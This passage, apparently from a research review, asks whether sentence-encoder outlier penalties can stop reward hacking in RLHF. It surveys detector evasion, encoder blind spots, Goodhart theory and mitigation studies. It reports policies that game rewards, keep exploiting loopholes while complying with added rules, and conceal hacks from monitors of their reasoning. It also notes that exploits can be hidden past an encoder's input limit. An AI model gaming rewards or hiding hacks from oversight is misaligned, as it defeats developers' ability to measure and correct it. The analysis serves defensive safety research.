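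The search could take impossibly long, so this is not a practical way to build a classifier, but it is useful for judging claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 14 published defenses and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. By analogy, the claim that a frozen encoder reveals every exploit close to a good response may be almost as strong as the claim that a reward model scores all those responses correctly.

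### Search using scores alone

An optimizer can also evade a detector without access to its gradients. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) used only the detector's score for each image. They searched over simple transformations of photographs of house numbers. One set changed brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and another rotated, shifted, scaled or slanted the image.

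Their search makes a random change to the current settings $u$ and measures the new outlier score. It always accepts a lower score and accepts an increase of $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is a constant called the temperature. With $T = 1$, an increase of 1 has a 37% chance of acceptance, which helps the search escape from dead ends. Over time, the search visits settings with probability

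$$p(u) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{s(u)}{T}\right)$$

The optimal policy for the penalized RLHF objective also contains an exponential of the negative outlier score, but it includes the reward and the reference model too.

Yoon and colleagues ran 2,000 steps for each of 5,000 images and kept the lowest-scoring version of each. The AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector fell from 0.993 to 0.747 with geometric transformations, to 0.581 with small changes to individual pixels, and to 0.484 with color changes, which involve only four adjustable numbers. The detector accepted pink and cyan images with high confidence. A color change is closer to what a policy might learn than a separate pattern of noise for each image, because one simple change can work on many inputs.

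The CSI detector kept an AUROC of 0.992 under the color changes, probably because its training had included similar ones. Training against one kind of change gave limited protection against another. Three detectors trained to withstand small pixel changes were much more vulnerable to geometric transformations than to those pixel changes, and the AUROC of one fell from 0.943 to 0.565. Images that fooled one detector often did not fool one of a different design, which supports combining dissimilar encoders. However, the Mahalanobis detector was vulnerable even to images found by attacking other detectors.

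As in Fort's experiments, these images had to pass only the detector. Two other studies show that score-based searches can also fool classifiers, though neither included an outlier detector. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content-moderation service that returned only its scores. They made harmless images register as explicit, violent or otherwise objectionable, with an average of about 3,000 queries per image.

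*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes an attack based on reinforcement learning, in which the reward is the log probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled a standard classifier on every image the classifier had originally labeled correctly, with a median of 50 queries. Against a classifier trained to resist attacks, it succeeded on 18% of 100 images, the same rate as a strong gradient-based attack.

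The method gets its gradients from a small network that it trains to predict the reward. After each query, it uses that network's predictions to adjust the attack 120 times. RLHF algorithms usually can't adjust the words of a response smoothly in this way, so the low number of queries may not carry over to text.

### Why a policy may find exploits harder to learn

This kind of search is harder in text because text does not allow arbitrarily small changes. Replacing a word may noticeably change a response's encoder vector, or produce an awkward sentence that increases KL divergence. Fort's results suggest that the number of adjustable values affects how well the attack works. At a resolution of 384 by 384, an image has 442,368 of them, and the attack reduced the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC to 0.413. When the attack could change only the 3,072 values of the original small image, the AUROC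 remained at 0.931. Text could still allow many exploits if responses of different quality have nearly identical encoder vectors.

A policy must also find exploits that work across prompts. Most of the image attacks design a new change for each image, and Krone and colleagues even train a new agent for each one. A language model has one set of weights for all prompts, so training favors behaviors that raise the average reward. If a phrase raises the penalized reward by 0.3 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest, its average gain is 0.14, so training would reinforce it. A trick that worked on only one prompt would add little to the average unless that prompt came up often. However, a large policy can learn different behaviors for different kinds of prompt.

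An image attack can also calculate a useful direction from any starting point, while RLHF learns only from the responses it happens to sample.

### Why a policy may find them easier to learn

An RLHF run has far more chances to find an exploit than an image attack does. The image attacks of Chen, Fort and Borji used between 10 and 60 steps, and Yoon and colleagues used 2,000 for each image. An RLHF run with 1,000 updates and 512 responses per update would score 512,000 responses. If the starting policy wrote an exploit once in 10,000 responses, the exploit would appear about once every 20 updates. Each appearance could make the next one more likely, and a habit learned on one prompt could spread to others.

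The policy also doesn't have to stay close to a fixed original. Chen and Fort allowed only tiny changes to each image, but a policy can replace a response with a completely different one. The new response adds little KL divergence if the reference model already assigns it high probability.

A separate sentence encoder could make exploits easier or harder than in Borji's experiment, because the encoder and the reward model may each detect differences that the other misses. When Borji altered images without a penalty while keeping ResNet-18's label, another image classifier, VGG-11, gave the original label to only half of them. If the encoder and the reward model differ in this way, the policy would have to satisfy two dissimilar networks, as the attack must when it targets an ensemble.

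Unlike RLHF, which only optimizes reward, the image attacks are designed to find failures. Borji's attack must move the image far from its original, and the attack of Bryniarski and colleagues must produce a wrong label. An RLHF policy can gain reward by writing better responses as well as by exploiting the reward model, and it may mostly improve its responses for much of training if those improvements are easier to find. High success rates in image attacks are therefore better evidence that typical-looking exploits exist than that RLHF would produce them.

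## What sentence encoders fail to distinguish

Adding "not" or changing one digit can reverse what a response means while barely moving its encoder vector, even though text does not allow the tiny adjustments that make image attacks easy. Sentence encoders often miss such edits, as well as some factual errors and differences in length. Reward models overrate some of the features that encoders miss. However, the evidence on encoders and on reward models comes from different texts, so this overlap is an inference.

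### How encoders learn to ignore detail

Sentence encoders learn from pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer. According to Hugging Face's *all mpnet base v2* page, the developers of all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder in MBR-BoN, used about a billion pairs. They used contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of each pair together and pushes other texts away. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, give a common form of the loss for a text $q$ and its partner $p^+$:

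$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_{p^-} e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^-)}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, usually multiplied by a constant, and the texts $p^-$ often come from other pairs chosen at random.

Random texts are usually on a different topic from $q$, so an encoder can reach a low loss by recognizing the topic. Suppose the constant is 20, the partner has a cosine of 0.8 with $q$, and ten random texts have a cosine of 0.1. The loss is then about 0.00001, which leaves almost nothing to correct. If one of the other texts were a negated version of $q$, also with a cosine of 0.8, the loss would be 0.69 and training would push the two apart. Without such examples, training does little to make the encoder register negation. It also encourages the encoder to ignore whatever tends to differ between partners, such as wording and style.

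Long responses lose more detail because the encoder has to fit many sentences into one vector. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, analyze an encoder that averages $k$ sentence vectors of length one. If the average cosine distance between two sentences is $C_{\text{pair}}$, the average distance from a sentence to the combined vector is

$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{k-1}{k}\, C_{\text{pair}}}$$

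For ten sentences with $C_{\text{pair}} = 0.5$, this is 0.26. Real encoders process the whole text together, but in a test with bge-large the two distances still had a rank correlation of 0.88.

In the same simplified model, replacing one of the ten sentences with another whose cosine to the original is 0.8 leaves the combined vector with a cosine of at least 0.996 to its old value. A single false sentence could therefore have almost no effect on the outlier score of a long answer.

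### Unrelated texts that models judged similar

*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that the failure can be much more extreme. With full access to the models' weights, the researchers searched for texts that a model would judge similar to an unrelated text. Some of these collisions were nonsense, and others came from a search that also favored fluent text.

| Task | Measure of success | Nonsense | More fluent text |
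|---|---|---:|---:|
| Recognizing paraphrases (two datasets) | Model accepts the text as a paraphrase | 98%, 97% | 99%, 89% |
| Retrieving documents | Irrelevant article enters the top ten | 50% | 12% |
| Suggesting a reply (two models) | Unrelated reply ranks first | 99.8%, 99.4% | 86%, 87% |
| Summarizing news | Unrelated sentence ranks first | 99% | 30% |

A filter that rejects text with a low probability under a language model worked well on the nonsense. A threshold that caught 90% of it rejected at most about 5% of genuine text. To catch 90% of the more fluent collisions, the filter had to reject between 14% and 95% of genuine text, depending on the dataset. The KL penalty in RLHF also depends on a language model's probabilities, so it might have similar trouble. (Even the more fluent collisions were often odd to read, with grammatical fragments strung together.)

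The reply test is the closest to an outlier penalty, since one of its models computes a vector for each text separately and then compares them. But the collisions only had to look similar to another text, not earn a high reward as well. They also transferred poorly to other models. Of the fluent collisions made for one BERT paraphrase model, 41% fooled a second BERT model trained with a different random seed, but none fooled a model built on RoBERTa. As with image detectors, two dissimilar encoders should be harder to fool than one.

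### Negation and swapped roles

More recent tests use ordinary sentences. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) started with pairs of paraphrases and changed the meaning of one sentence while keeping most of its words. They then counted how often an encoder placed the altered sentence at least as close to the original as the true paraphrase. Across 29 encoders, this happened for 31.0% of the sentences with a word replaced by its opposite, 29.2% of those with an added negation, 20.8% of those with swapped roles (such as "the tiger bites the snake" for "the snake bites the tiger") and 10.3% of those with a detail left out.

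These figures probably understate the problem for an outlier penalty. An encoder passes the test if it gives the paraphrase a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the negated sentence 0.90, but a negated sentence that close to a good one would usually receive almost the same penalty.

Truong and colleagues tested all-mpnet-base-v2 on a harder negation benchmark, where the encoder must match two queries that differ in a negation to the correct two documents. It scored 8.1%, worse than the 25% expected from guessing. An encoder that ignores the negation picks the same document for both queries, so it gets one of them wrong and fails the pair. They also measured the cosine similarity of three sentences to "Global warming is real." The sentence calling it a hoax scored highest, at 0.81, followed by the one saying there is no doubt about it (0.78) and the one saying there is not enough evidence for it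 (0.72).

Results for all-mpnet-base-v2 vary with the test, though. Li and colleagues found it the most robust across different kinds of edit, but it ranked eighth overall.

### Numbers and factual errors

Most encoders barely distinguish a number that answers a question from one that doesn't. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each paired with two answers that differed only in the number, for example 20% and 5%. The encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was highest for simple decimals such as 0.8, at 62%, and no better than chance for four-digit whole numbers.

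Surrounding text made differences between numbers harder to detect. Deng and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to encode a sentence about a shareholder with every holding from 1 to 1,000. Sentences with neighboring numbers had vectors with cosines close to 1, while the cosines for numbers encoded alone were more spread out.

The errors also occur outside finance. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 encoders on comparisons of physical quantities, such as whether 2 meters is closer to 2.5 meters or to 7 meters. The encoders ranked 68% of the comparisons correctly, where chance is again 50%. The two encoders that Opitz and Michail examined most closely both placed 2.5 meters nearer to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters, apparently because the numerals look alike.

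Factual errors in fluent text are even harder to detect. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested whether similarity to a source document can reveal false answers, using thresholds chosen to catch about 95% of them. The method flagged no correct answers when the false ones were taken from other questions. But when ChatGPT had written the false answers, an encoder from the BGE family and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large each flagged every correct answer as well.

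A score can carry some information even if its false-alarm rate is 100% at a strict threshold. A combined score that included embedding similarity averaged 0.332 for false answers and 0.302 for correct ones, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12. If both distributions are roughly normal, the AUROC is about 0.56, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge the same kind of answer, had a false-alarm rate of 7% but caught only 67% of the errors. Sinha estimates that embeddings would have a false-alarm rate of about 78% at that same detection rate.

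An outlier penalty uses even less information than Sinha's detector, which could compare an answer with the document it was supposed to follow. The penalty compares an answer only with other responses.

### Length

The effect of text length on cosine similarity depends on the encoder. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured the average cosine between comments of equal length. The average rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150 words with BGE, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with all-mpnet-base-v2.

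For BGE, these figures imply that the average cosine distance to the centroid of equally long comments falls from about 0.33 to 0.22. (The average cosine to the centroid is approximately the square root of the average cosine between comments.) Longer comments were also closer to the average direction of the whole collection. A penalty based on distance from that direction could encourage longer responses, adding to any length bias in the reward model.

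With all-mpnet-base-v2, the penalty would probably have little effect in either direction, although the vectors could still shift with length in ways this average does not capture. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reports a similar result for a smaller encoder, where no single dimension correlated with length strongly enough to affect cosine similarity much.

### Text and prompts that the encoder never receives

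By default, all-mpnet-base-v2 cannot distinguish texts that differ only after the first 384 word pieces, the short units into which it splits text, because it discards everything after them. Tom Aarsen of the Sentence Transformers project confirmed this limit in paulmoonraker's discussion *max model size / max seq length*. Users can raise the limit to 512, which probably reduces quality, but the model crashes on anything longer.

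Two responses that share their first 384 word pieces therefore have the same vector and outlier score. In a response of 1,024 word pieces, the last 640 have no effect on the score, so a policy could keep its opening typical and put its exploits later. Developers can avoid this by scoring long responses in several passages or by choosing an encoder with a higher limit, but the other blind spots would remain.

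An encoder that receives only the response also cannot detect whether it answers the prompt, so careful tax advice would look typical even after a question about a rash. Encoding the prompt and response together would supply the missing information, but the encoder might not use it well. In Deng and colleagues' test, the encoders had the question and still chose between the two numbers almost at random. A long prompt would also leave less room for the response. With 200 word pieces of prompt, all-mpnet-base-v2 can take only 184 word pieces of the response.

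### Where these blind spots meet reward-model biases

An exploit also requires a reward-model error involving a difference that the encoder misses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists biases toward overconfidence, agreement with the user, particular writing styles and made-up supporting details, among others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models' preferences with people's and finds miscalibration above 50% for vague answers and jargon, about 15% for structured formatting, and substantial miscalibration for length and flattery.

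Length bias varies between reward models. On mathematics questions, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older DeBERTa model rewarded wordiness, while some leading models overcorrected and penalized it. Length can also be an advantage. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

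The table pairs these biases with the encoder results. "Both sides measured" means that separate tests cover the reward model and the encoder, not that anyone tested both on the same responses.

| Feature of the response | Reward models | Sentence encoders | Evidence for an overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | Some overrate it, others penalize it | BGE places longer texts nearer the average; all-mpnet-base-v2 changes little | Inferred; both sides measured |
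| Made-up details | Overrated | Similarity scores barely separate false answers from correct ones | Inferred; both sides measured |
| Confident tone | Overrated | Cosine does not follow the degree of certainty in one example | Inferred; weak on the encoder side |
| Lists and other formatting | Slightly overrated | No direct measurement, but lists are common in ordinary responses | Inferred; encoder side untested |
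| Flattery, vagueness, jargon | Overrated | No direct measurement | Inferred; encoder side untested |
| Faults late in a long response | One model overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle | Text past the input limit has no effect | Inferred; certain on the encoder side |

Made-up details are probably the strongest candidate for an exploit. They can make an answer look more thorough without making its topic or style unusual, and a policy can add them to answers on almost any subject. A confident tone is also a plausible candidate, but there is little evidence for it, since Truong and colleagues compared only three sentences with a fourth and did not measure the distance between a hedged and a confident response.

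A simple, direct test would be to take pairs of responses that differ in one of these features and measure how the reward, outlier score and human rating change within each pair. This would show whether the two weaknesses occur together, but not whether a policy would learn to exploit them.

### Whether a larger encoder would help

Many of these figures come from small or old encoders, and newer ones detect more of these distinctions. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested encoders on three-choice questions using sentences that combine negation with opposites. The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 was right 31% of the time, slightly below chance, while gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which is based on a 7-billion-parameter language model, was right 82% of the time. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because another encoder based on a 7-billion-parameter model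 scored only 59%.

Some of the missing information is already in the vectors. Cao gave more weight to the dimensions that best separated negated sentences from paraphrases, without changing the encoders. With 200 training examples, this raised the average accuracy of eight mostly mid-sized encoders from 59% to 74%. Retraining can also help. Truong and colleagues raised all-mpnet-base-v2's score on their two-query benchmark from 8.1% to 40.6% by training it on negated and hedged sentences, and its average on general tasks fell by less than two points.

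Large encoders also seem to represent who did what to whom. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reconstructed the vectors of simple sentences from their subject, verb and object. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the reconstruction explained 96% of the variation in test sentences, and 94% when some nouns appeared in roles they didn't have in the training sentences. This is good evidence that the vectors have a regular structure, but much of the variation may come from which words appear. The result also doesn't show how far apart the vectors of two sentences are when their subject and object are swapped.

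Encoders have improved much less on numbers. In Deng and colleagues' test, encoders based on large language models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for older designs. Opitz and Michail found no clear benefit from size. The Qwen3 encoder with 8 billion parameters scored 68.8%, and the one with 0.6 billion scored 69.4%. Fitting new weights to the dimensions raised the average rank correlation only from 33 to 36 out of 100. *TabEmbed* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Embedding's similarity scores often showed almost no correlation with whether a number satisfied a condition such as "greater than 500".

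The penalty might be ineffective even if the encoder registered every detail, because an outlier score measures how common a response's features are, not whether the response is right. Suppose one coordinate of the vector is −1 when a response denies a claim and 1 when it affirms it. If 10% of the reference responses are denials, the coordinate has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. On its own, it adds 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance of a denial and 0.11 to that of an affirmation. The penalty would discourage correct denials and barely affect false affirmations.

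The penalty could catch false claims only if the vector reflected whether a claim is true and the reference set contained mostly true claims.

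## Penalties that a policy satisfies while the exploit continues

A second-order Goodhart effect occurs when a policy learns to satisfy a penalty in ways that stop the penalty from protecting the true reward. The closest evidence on whether this would happen with an outlier penalty comes from theorems about the KL penalty and from policies trained against written rules.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a diagnostic score for legal answers. Before training, the score ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Afterward, nearly all answers scored about 0.99, and nearly all were wrong. The score shared features with the reward, so it rose along with the reward and was no longer useful as a warning. The paper concludes that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the reward it monitors. Independence may not be enough for an outlier penalty, because the outlier score is part of the training objective.

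### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually summarized as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, because selecting for a high proxy reward also selects for favorable noise. If the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed with a variance of 1, a response with a proxy reward 4 above average has an expected true reward only 2 above average. The noise makes optimization less effective, but the true reward still rises.

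Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. For example, a reward model fitted to ordinary responses may be badly wrong about strange ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of their own environment, observes that typical outputs avoid this failure, which is the main argument for an outlier penalty.

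Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to reward length because informative answers tend to be long. A policy can then add words without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe interventions on a shared cause of the measure and the goal, and an outlier penalty could act as one. Suppose the proxy and true rewards each equal a shared factor with variance 3 plus independent variation with variance 1, which gives them a correlation of 0.75. If the encoder registers only the shared factor and the penalty holds that factor fixed, the two rewards are uncorrelated among the remaining responses, so the reward model gives no guidance about their quality.

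In adversarial Goodhart, an agent's goals differ from those of the regulator who chose the measure. One form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent raises the measure by changing a factor that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the measure. An encoder-blind direction is such a factor, so an outlier penalty could prevent extremal Goodhart but produce a cobra effect instead.

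A policy can satisfy the penalty and keep exploiting the reward model without representing the penalty internally. Gao and colleagues reserve "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and they thought the models in their experiments could not do this.

### Large exploits at a small KL cost

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty, the usual guard against reward hacking, can fail completely. The result depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, as $1/t^2$ does. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

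By the theorem, if the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target average reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches that reward within that budget.

To see why, take a policy that behaves like the reference model except that it produces rewards above $t$ with probability $c/t$. Its average reward rises by about $c$ or more, whatever the value of $t$. The KL cost is roughly

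$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\!\left(\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\hat r > t)}\right)$$

Let the gain $c$ be 10 and let $\Pr(\hat r > t)$ be $1/t^2$. The KL penalty is about 0.09 nats at $t = 1{,}000$ and about 0.0002 nats at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, so the policy gets the same gain with a smaller penalty by making its exploits rarer and more extreme. If the probability is $e^{-t}$ instead, the penalty is about 10 nats at both values, and with a normal distribution it keeps growing with $t$.

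If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model must have almost the same average true reward. Nearly all of its extra proxy reward therefore comes from the reward model's errors. Such a policy would answer normally almost every time and occasionally write something with an extremely high score.

The KL penalty works if the errors and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit. Under these conditions, reducing the penalty's weight toward zero makes the expected true reward grow without limit.

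The theorem for heavy tails proves that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed penalty weight, reward and KL divergence will more likely grow together, possibly along with true reward. They worry more about training that caps the KL divergence. A policy at the cap can still raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme, and lowering the quality of its other responses may help it stay within the cap. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case.

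### Tests of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify, but most of the evidence was consistent with light tails.

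Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The highest reward they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and that sequence had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. Using it in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. With the same KL divergence, a policy could raise its reward far more by producing more of the ordinary responses that the reward model already scores highly.

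These results suggest that the catastrophic case is unlikely for the two models tested. They are weaker evidence against smaller failures, because the researchers measured the tails of the reward rather than the tails of its error, and acknowledge that error and true quality are probably not independent.

Dependence can make optimization harmful even with light tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze a true reward and an error that are jointly normal. If their variances are $a$ and $b$ and their covariance is $c$, then selecting responses whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold $m$ gives an average true reward of about

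$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m$$

The true reward is guaranteed to rise with the proxy reward under the assumption that the true reward varies more than the error does. Without that assumption, it can fall. For example, if the true reward has variance $a = 1$, the error has variance $b = 4$ and their covariance is $c = -1.5$, the true reward falls by 0.25 on average for each extra unit of proxy reward. An outlier penalty can create this situation by suppressing the part of quality that the encoder registers, as in the two-variable example, where every variable is normally distributed.

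Heavy-tailed error can be worse when it also depends on the true reward. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), the tail of the error determines whether excessive optimization is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the true reward is small. As the proxy reward rises, the true reward falls to its minimum, whereas in *Catastrophic Goodhart* it only returns to the reference model's level.

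### From KL divergence to outlier scores

Part of the theorem also applies to an outlier penalty. Suppose the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed among responses with ordinary encoder vectors. A policy can then make the most overrated of those responses slightly more common. The KL penalty stays close to zero, and the average outlier score barely changes because the added responses are rare and have ordinary encoder vectors. Combining the two penalties doesn't prevent this exploit, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

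Unlike the KL penalty, the outlier penalty for a response does not depend on how often the policy writes it. If a strange response has a reward 50 above average and an outlier score 20 above average, its penalized reward is 10 above average when $\lambda$ is 2 and 10 below average when $\lambda$ is 3. Writing the response less often reduces its contributions to the average reward and the average penalty by the same proportion.

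An outlier penalty could prevent catastrophic exploits that the KL penalty allows, provided that they look unusual and the penalty grows at least as fast as the reward. Cosine distance can't keep up with unbounded rewards because it never exceeds 2. Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit, but neither distance restrains an exploit that changes the output in ways the encoder doesn't represent.

### Loopholes that comply with the rules

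Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained policies whose reward included explicit penalties. They built 72 simulated environments from regulations, including 32 based on real rules that authorities later amended to close loopholes. The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, received the original rules and a scoring scheme and proposed a strategy. A second language model worked out the strategy's consequences and scored it. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system added a new rule against it to later prompts. Strategies that broke any added rule received zero reward.

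The researchers measured recall, the share of the historical amendments whose loopholes the policy found. Reinforcement learning reached 61%, compared with 54% for best-of-*N* sampling with the same number of responses. Repeatedly prompting an untrained model with the growing list of rules reached 43%, so the rules alone did not drive the search for new loopholes. Four other language models trained in the same way reached between 46% and 52%.

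To test stronger penalties, Liu and colleagues multiplied the negative terms in the scoring scheme by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but recall stayed largely flat. Even at a factor of 20, the policy found most of the loopholes.

An example about airline tickets suggests why. The policy received points for arriving cheaply, but the airline could confiscate the miles of travelers who broke its terms. After training, the policy recommended "hidden city" tickets, where the traveler books a longer route and gets off at a stopover. It also advised travelers to take only carry-on luggage and not to link a frequent-flyer account. A larger penalty for confiscated miles would do little to discourage a strategy that puts no miles at risk. Similarly, increasing $\lambda$ does not change the relative odds of two responses with equal outlier scores.

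The sweep is limited evidence about penalties in general, for two reasons. First, the training reward depended mainly on how a strategy's score ranked against others for the same prompt, so a penalty 20 times as large had little effect unless it changed that ranking. Second, recall counts every loophole found during training, so it doesn't measure how often the finished policy would use one.

Of the other defenses, lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3, which makes the policy's output less varied, was the most effective, but it only reduced average recall across three environments from 0.70 with no defense to 0.57. A KL penalty, an entropy term and periodic resets of the trained weights made only marginal differences.

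Liu and colleagues also extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five environments. Scores peaked early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. In the environments for drug patents and credit cards, the policy kept the same exploit and adjusted its wording to comply with each new rule. The researchers explain that many of the added rules targeted the visible form of a strategy rather than the mechanism that made it profitable. Later strategies often scored low, though, so the rules may have made the exploits less rewarding even when they didn't eliminate them.

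This is good evidence that training can satisfy an explicit constraint while an exploit continues. It is weaker evidence about encoders, because the policy could read the rules and the reward came from a simulator, not from a reward model trained on human preferences.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%.

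### A penalty that detects every exploit

Penalties can work well when they detect the exploit itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a policy solves number puzzles by writing code, and the only way to earn the reward without a correct solution is to tamper with a file. A simple file comparison detects every such change. With a penalty based on this check, hacking fell below 20% and the true reward recovered and kept improving. The benefit extended to other programming tests, including one where increasing the penalty reduced the hacking rate from 38% to 15%.

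Every exploit requires a change that the file comparison detects, so there is no equivalent of a direction that the encoder cannot detect. An outlier score is not tied to the reward model's errors in this way. The success of *Countdown-Code* therefore supports penalizing the exploit itself more than penalizing unusual outputs.

### Penalties that change during training

If a policy can work around a fixed guard, developers can update the guard. Wang and Huang note that when a policy games a fixed evaluation system, extending the system's coverage can improve the outcome. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tests Dynalize, a method for making such updates automatically.

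Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses, their reward-model scores, and labels showing which responses training is reinforcing. It looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favor and may add one written penalty. A smaller language model then checks every new response against the active penalties. The reward at step $t$ is

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

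where $B_t$ is the current list of penalties and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows pattern $j$ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so a response with three of the patterns loses 1.5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses trigger it.

The policies were 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models trained for 200 steps on counseling conversations and short stories. The true reward was the score on an outside benchmark for each task.

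| Task and checkpoint | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counseling, best | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counseling, final | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories, best | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, final | 54.8 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. With evolving penalties, the final policies did better on the benchmarks than the best checkpoints from ordinary training, even though their reward-model scores were lower. Their benchmark scores still ended somewhat below their peaks. Some hacking may therefore have continued, although choosing the best of several noisy checkpoints also exaggerates the decline.

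About half of the improvement in counseling came from one of the benchmark's five categories, which measures whether replies are natural and free of repeated phrases and formulas. The penalties targeted many such patterns. The other four categories also improved, by 0.19 to 0.35 points, so the benefit was not limited to style.

Many of the exploits would probably have had ordinary encoder embeddings. Under standard training, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story contained the word "galactic". A single reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless. The problem only becomes visible across many responses, like the rise in lists that Eisenstein and colleagues observed. Dynalize compares several responses at once.

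The language model can still miss exploits that are rare or have no recognizable pattern, because it must find evidence of a pattern in responses to at least two different prompts. If 10% of responses contain an exploit, a sample of 32 has about an 84% chance of including enough evidence, assuming the exploit occurs independently in each response. If only 1% contain it, the chance is about 4%. Invented facts could be common and still hard to detect, since each one may be different and look plausible.

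### Whether updating made the difference

The main comparison is between evolving penalties and no penalties, so it can't separate the benefit of updating penalties from the benefit of having written penalties at all. A fixed list of the same patterns might have worked about as well, but developers would have had to predict them before training, and some became common only later. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread as quickly with Dynalize as without it until it added a penalty that explicitly covered them.

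Baldo and colleagues tested one fixed correction by retraining the counseling reward model on the exploits they had found. They paired responses that triggered no penalties with responses that triggered at least one, and added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 examples. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy on the new reward model alone, the benchmark score again rose and then fell. When they ran Dynalize with the new reward model, they found mostly different patterns from before.

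This is the clearest evidence in the study that a list made in advance can become outdated. Retraining in Adv-RM gave longer-lasting protection, but that method searched for adversarial responses. Baldo and colleagues might also have had a better result with new human labels. They chose the preferred responses partly for their high scores from the old reward model, so any error not on their list could pass to the new model.

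Evolving penalties continued to work with the retrained reward model and in multi-turn conversations between the policy and a simulated patient. Some patterns from the single-turn test also appeared in the multi-turn test, so developers could reuse part of an earlier list of patterns as long as they kept looking for new ones.

### How developers could update an encoder-based penalty

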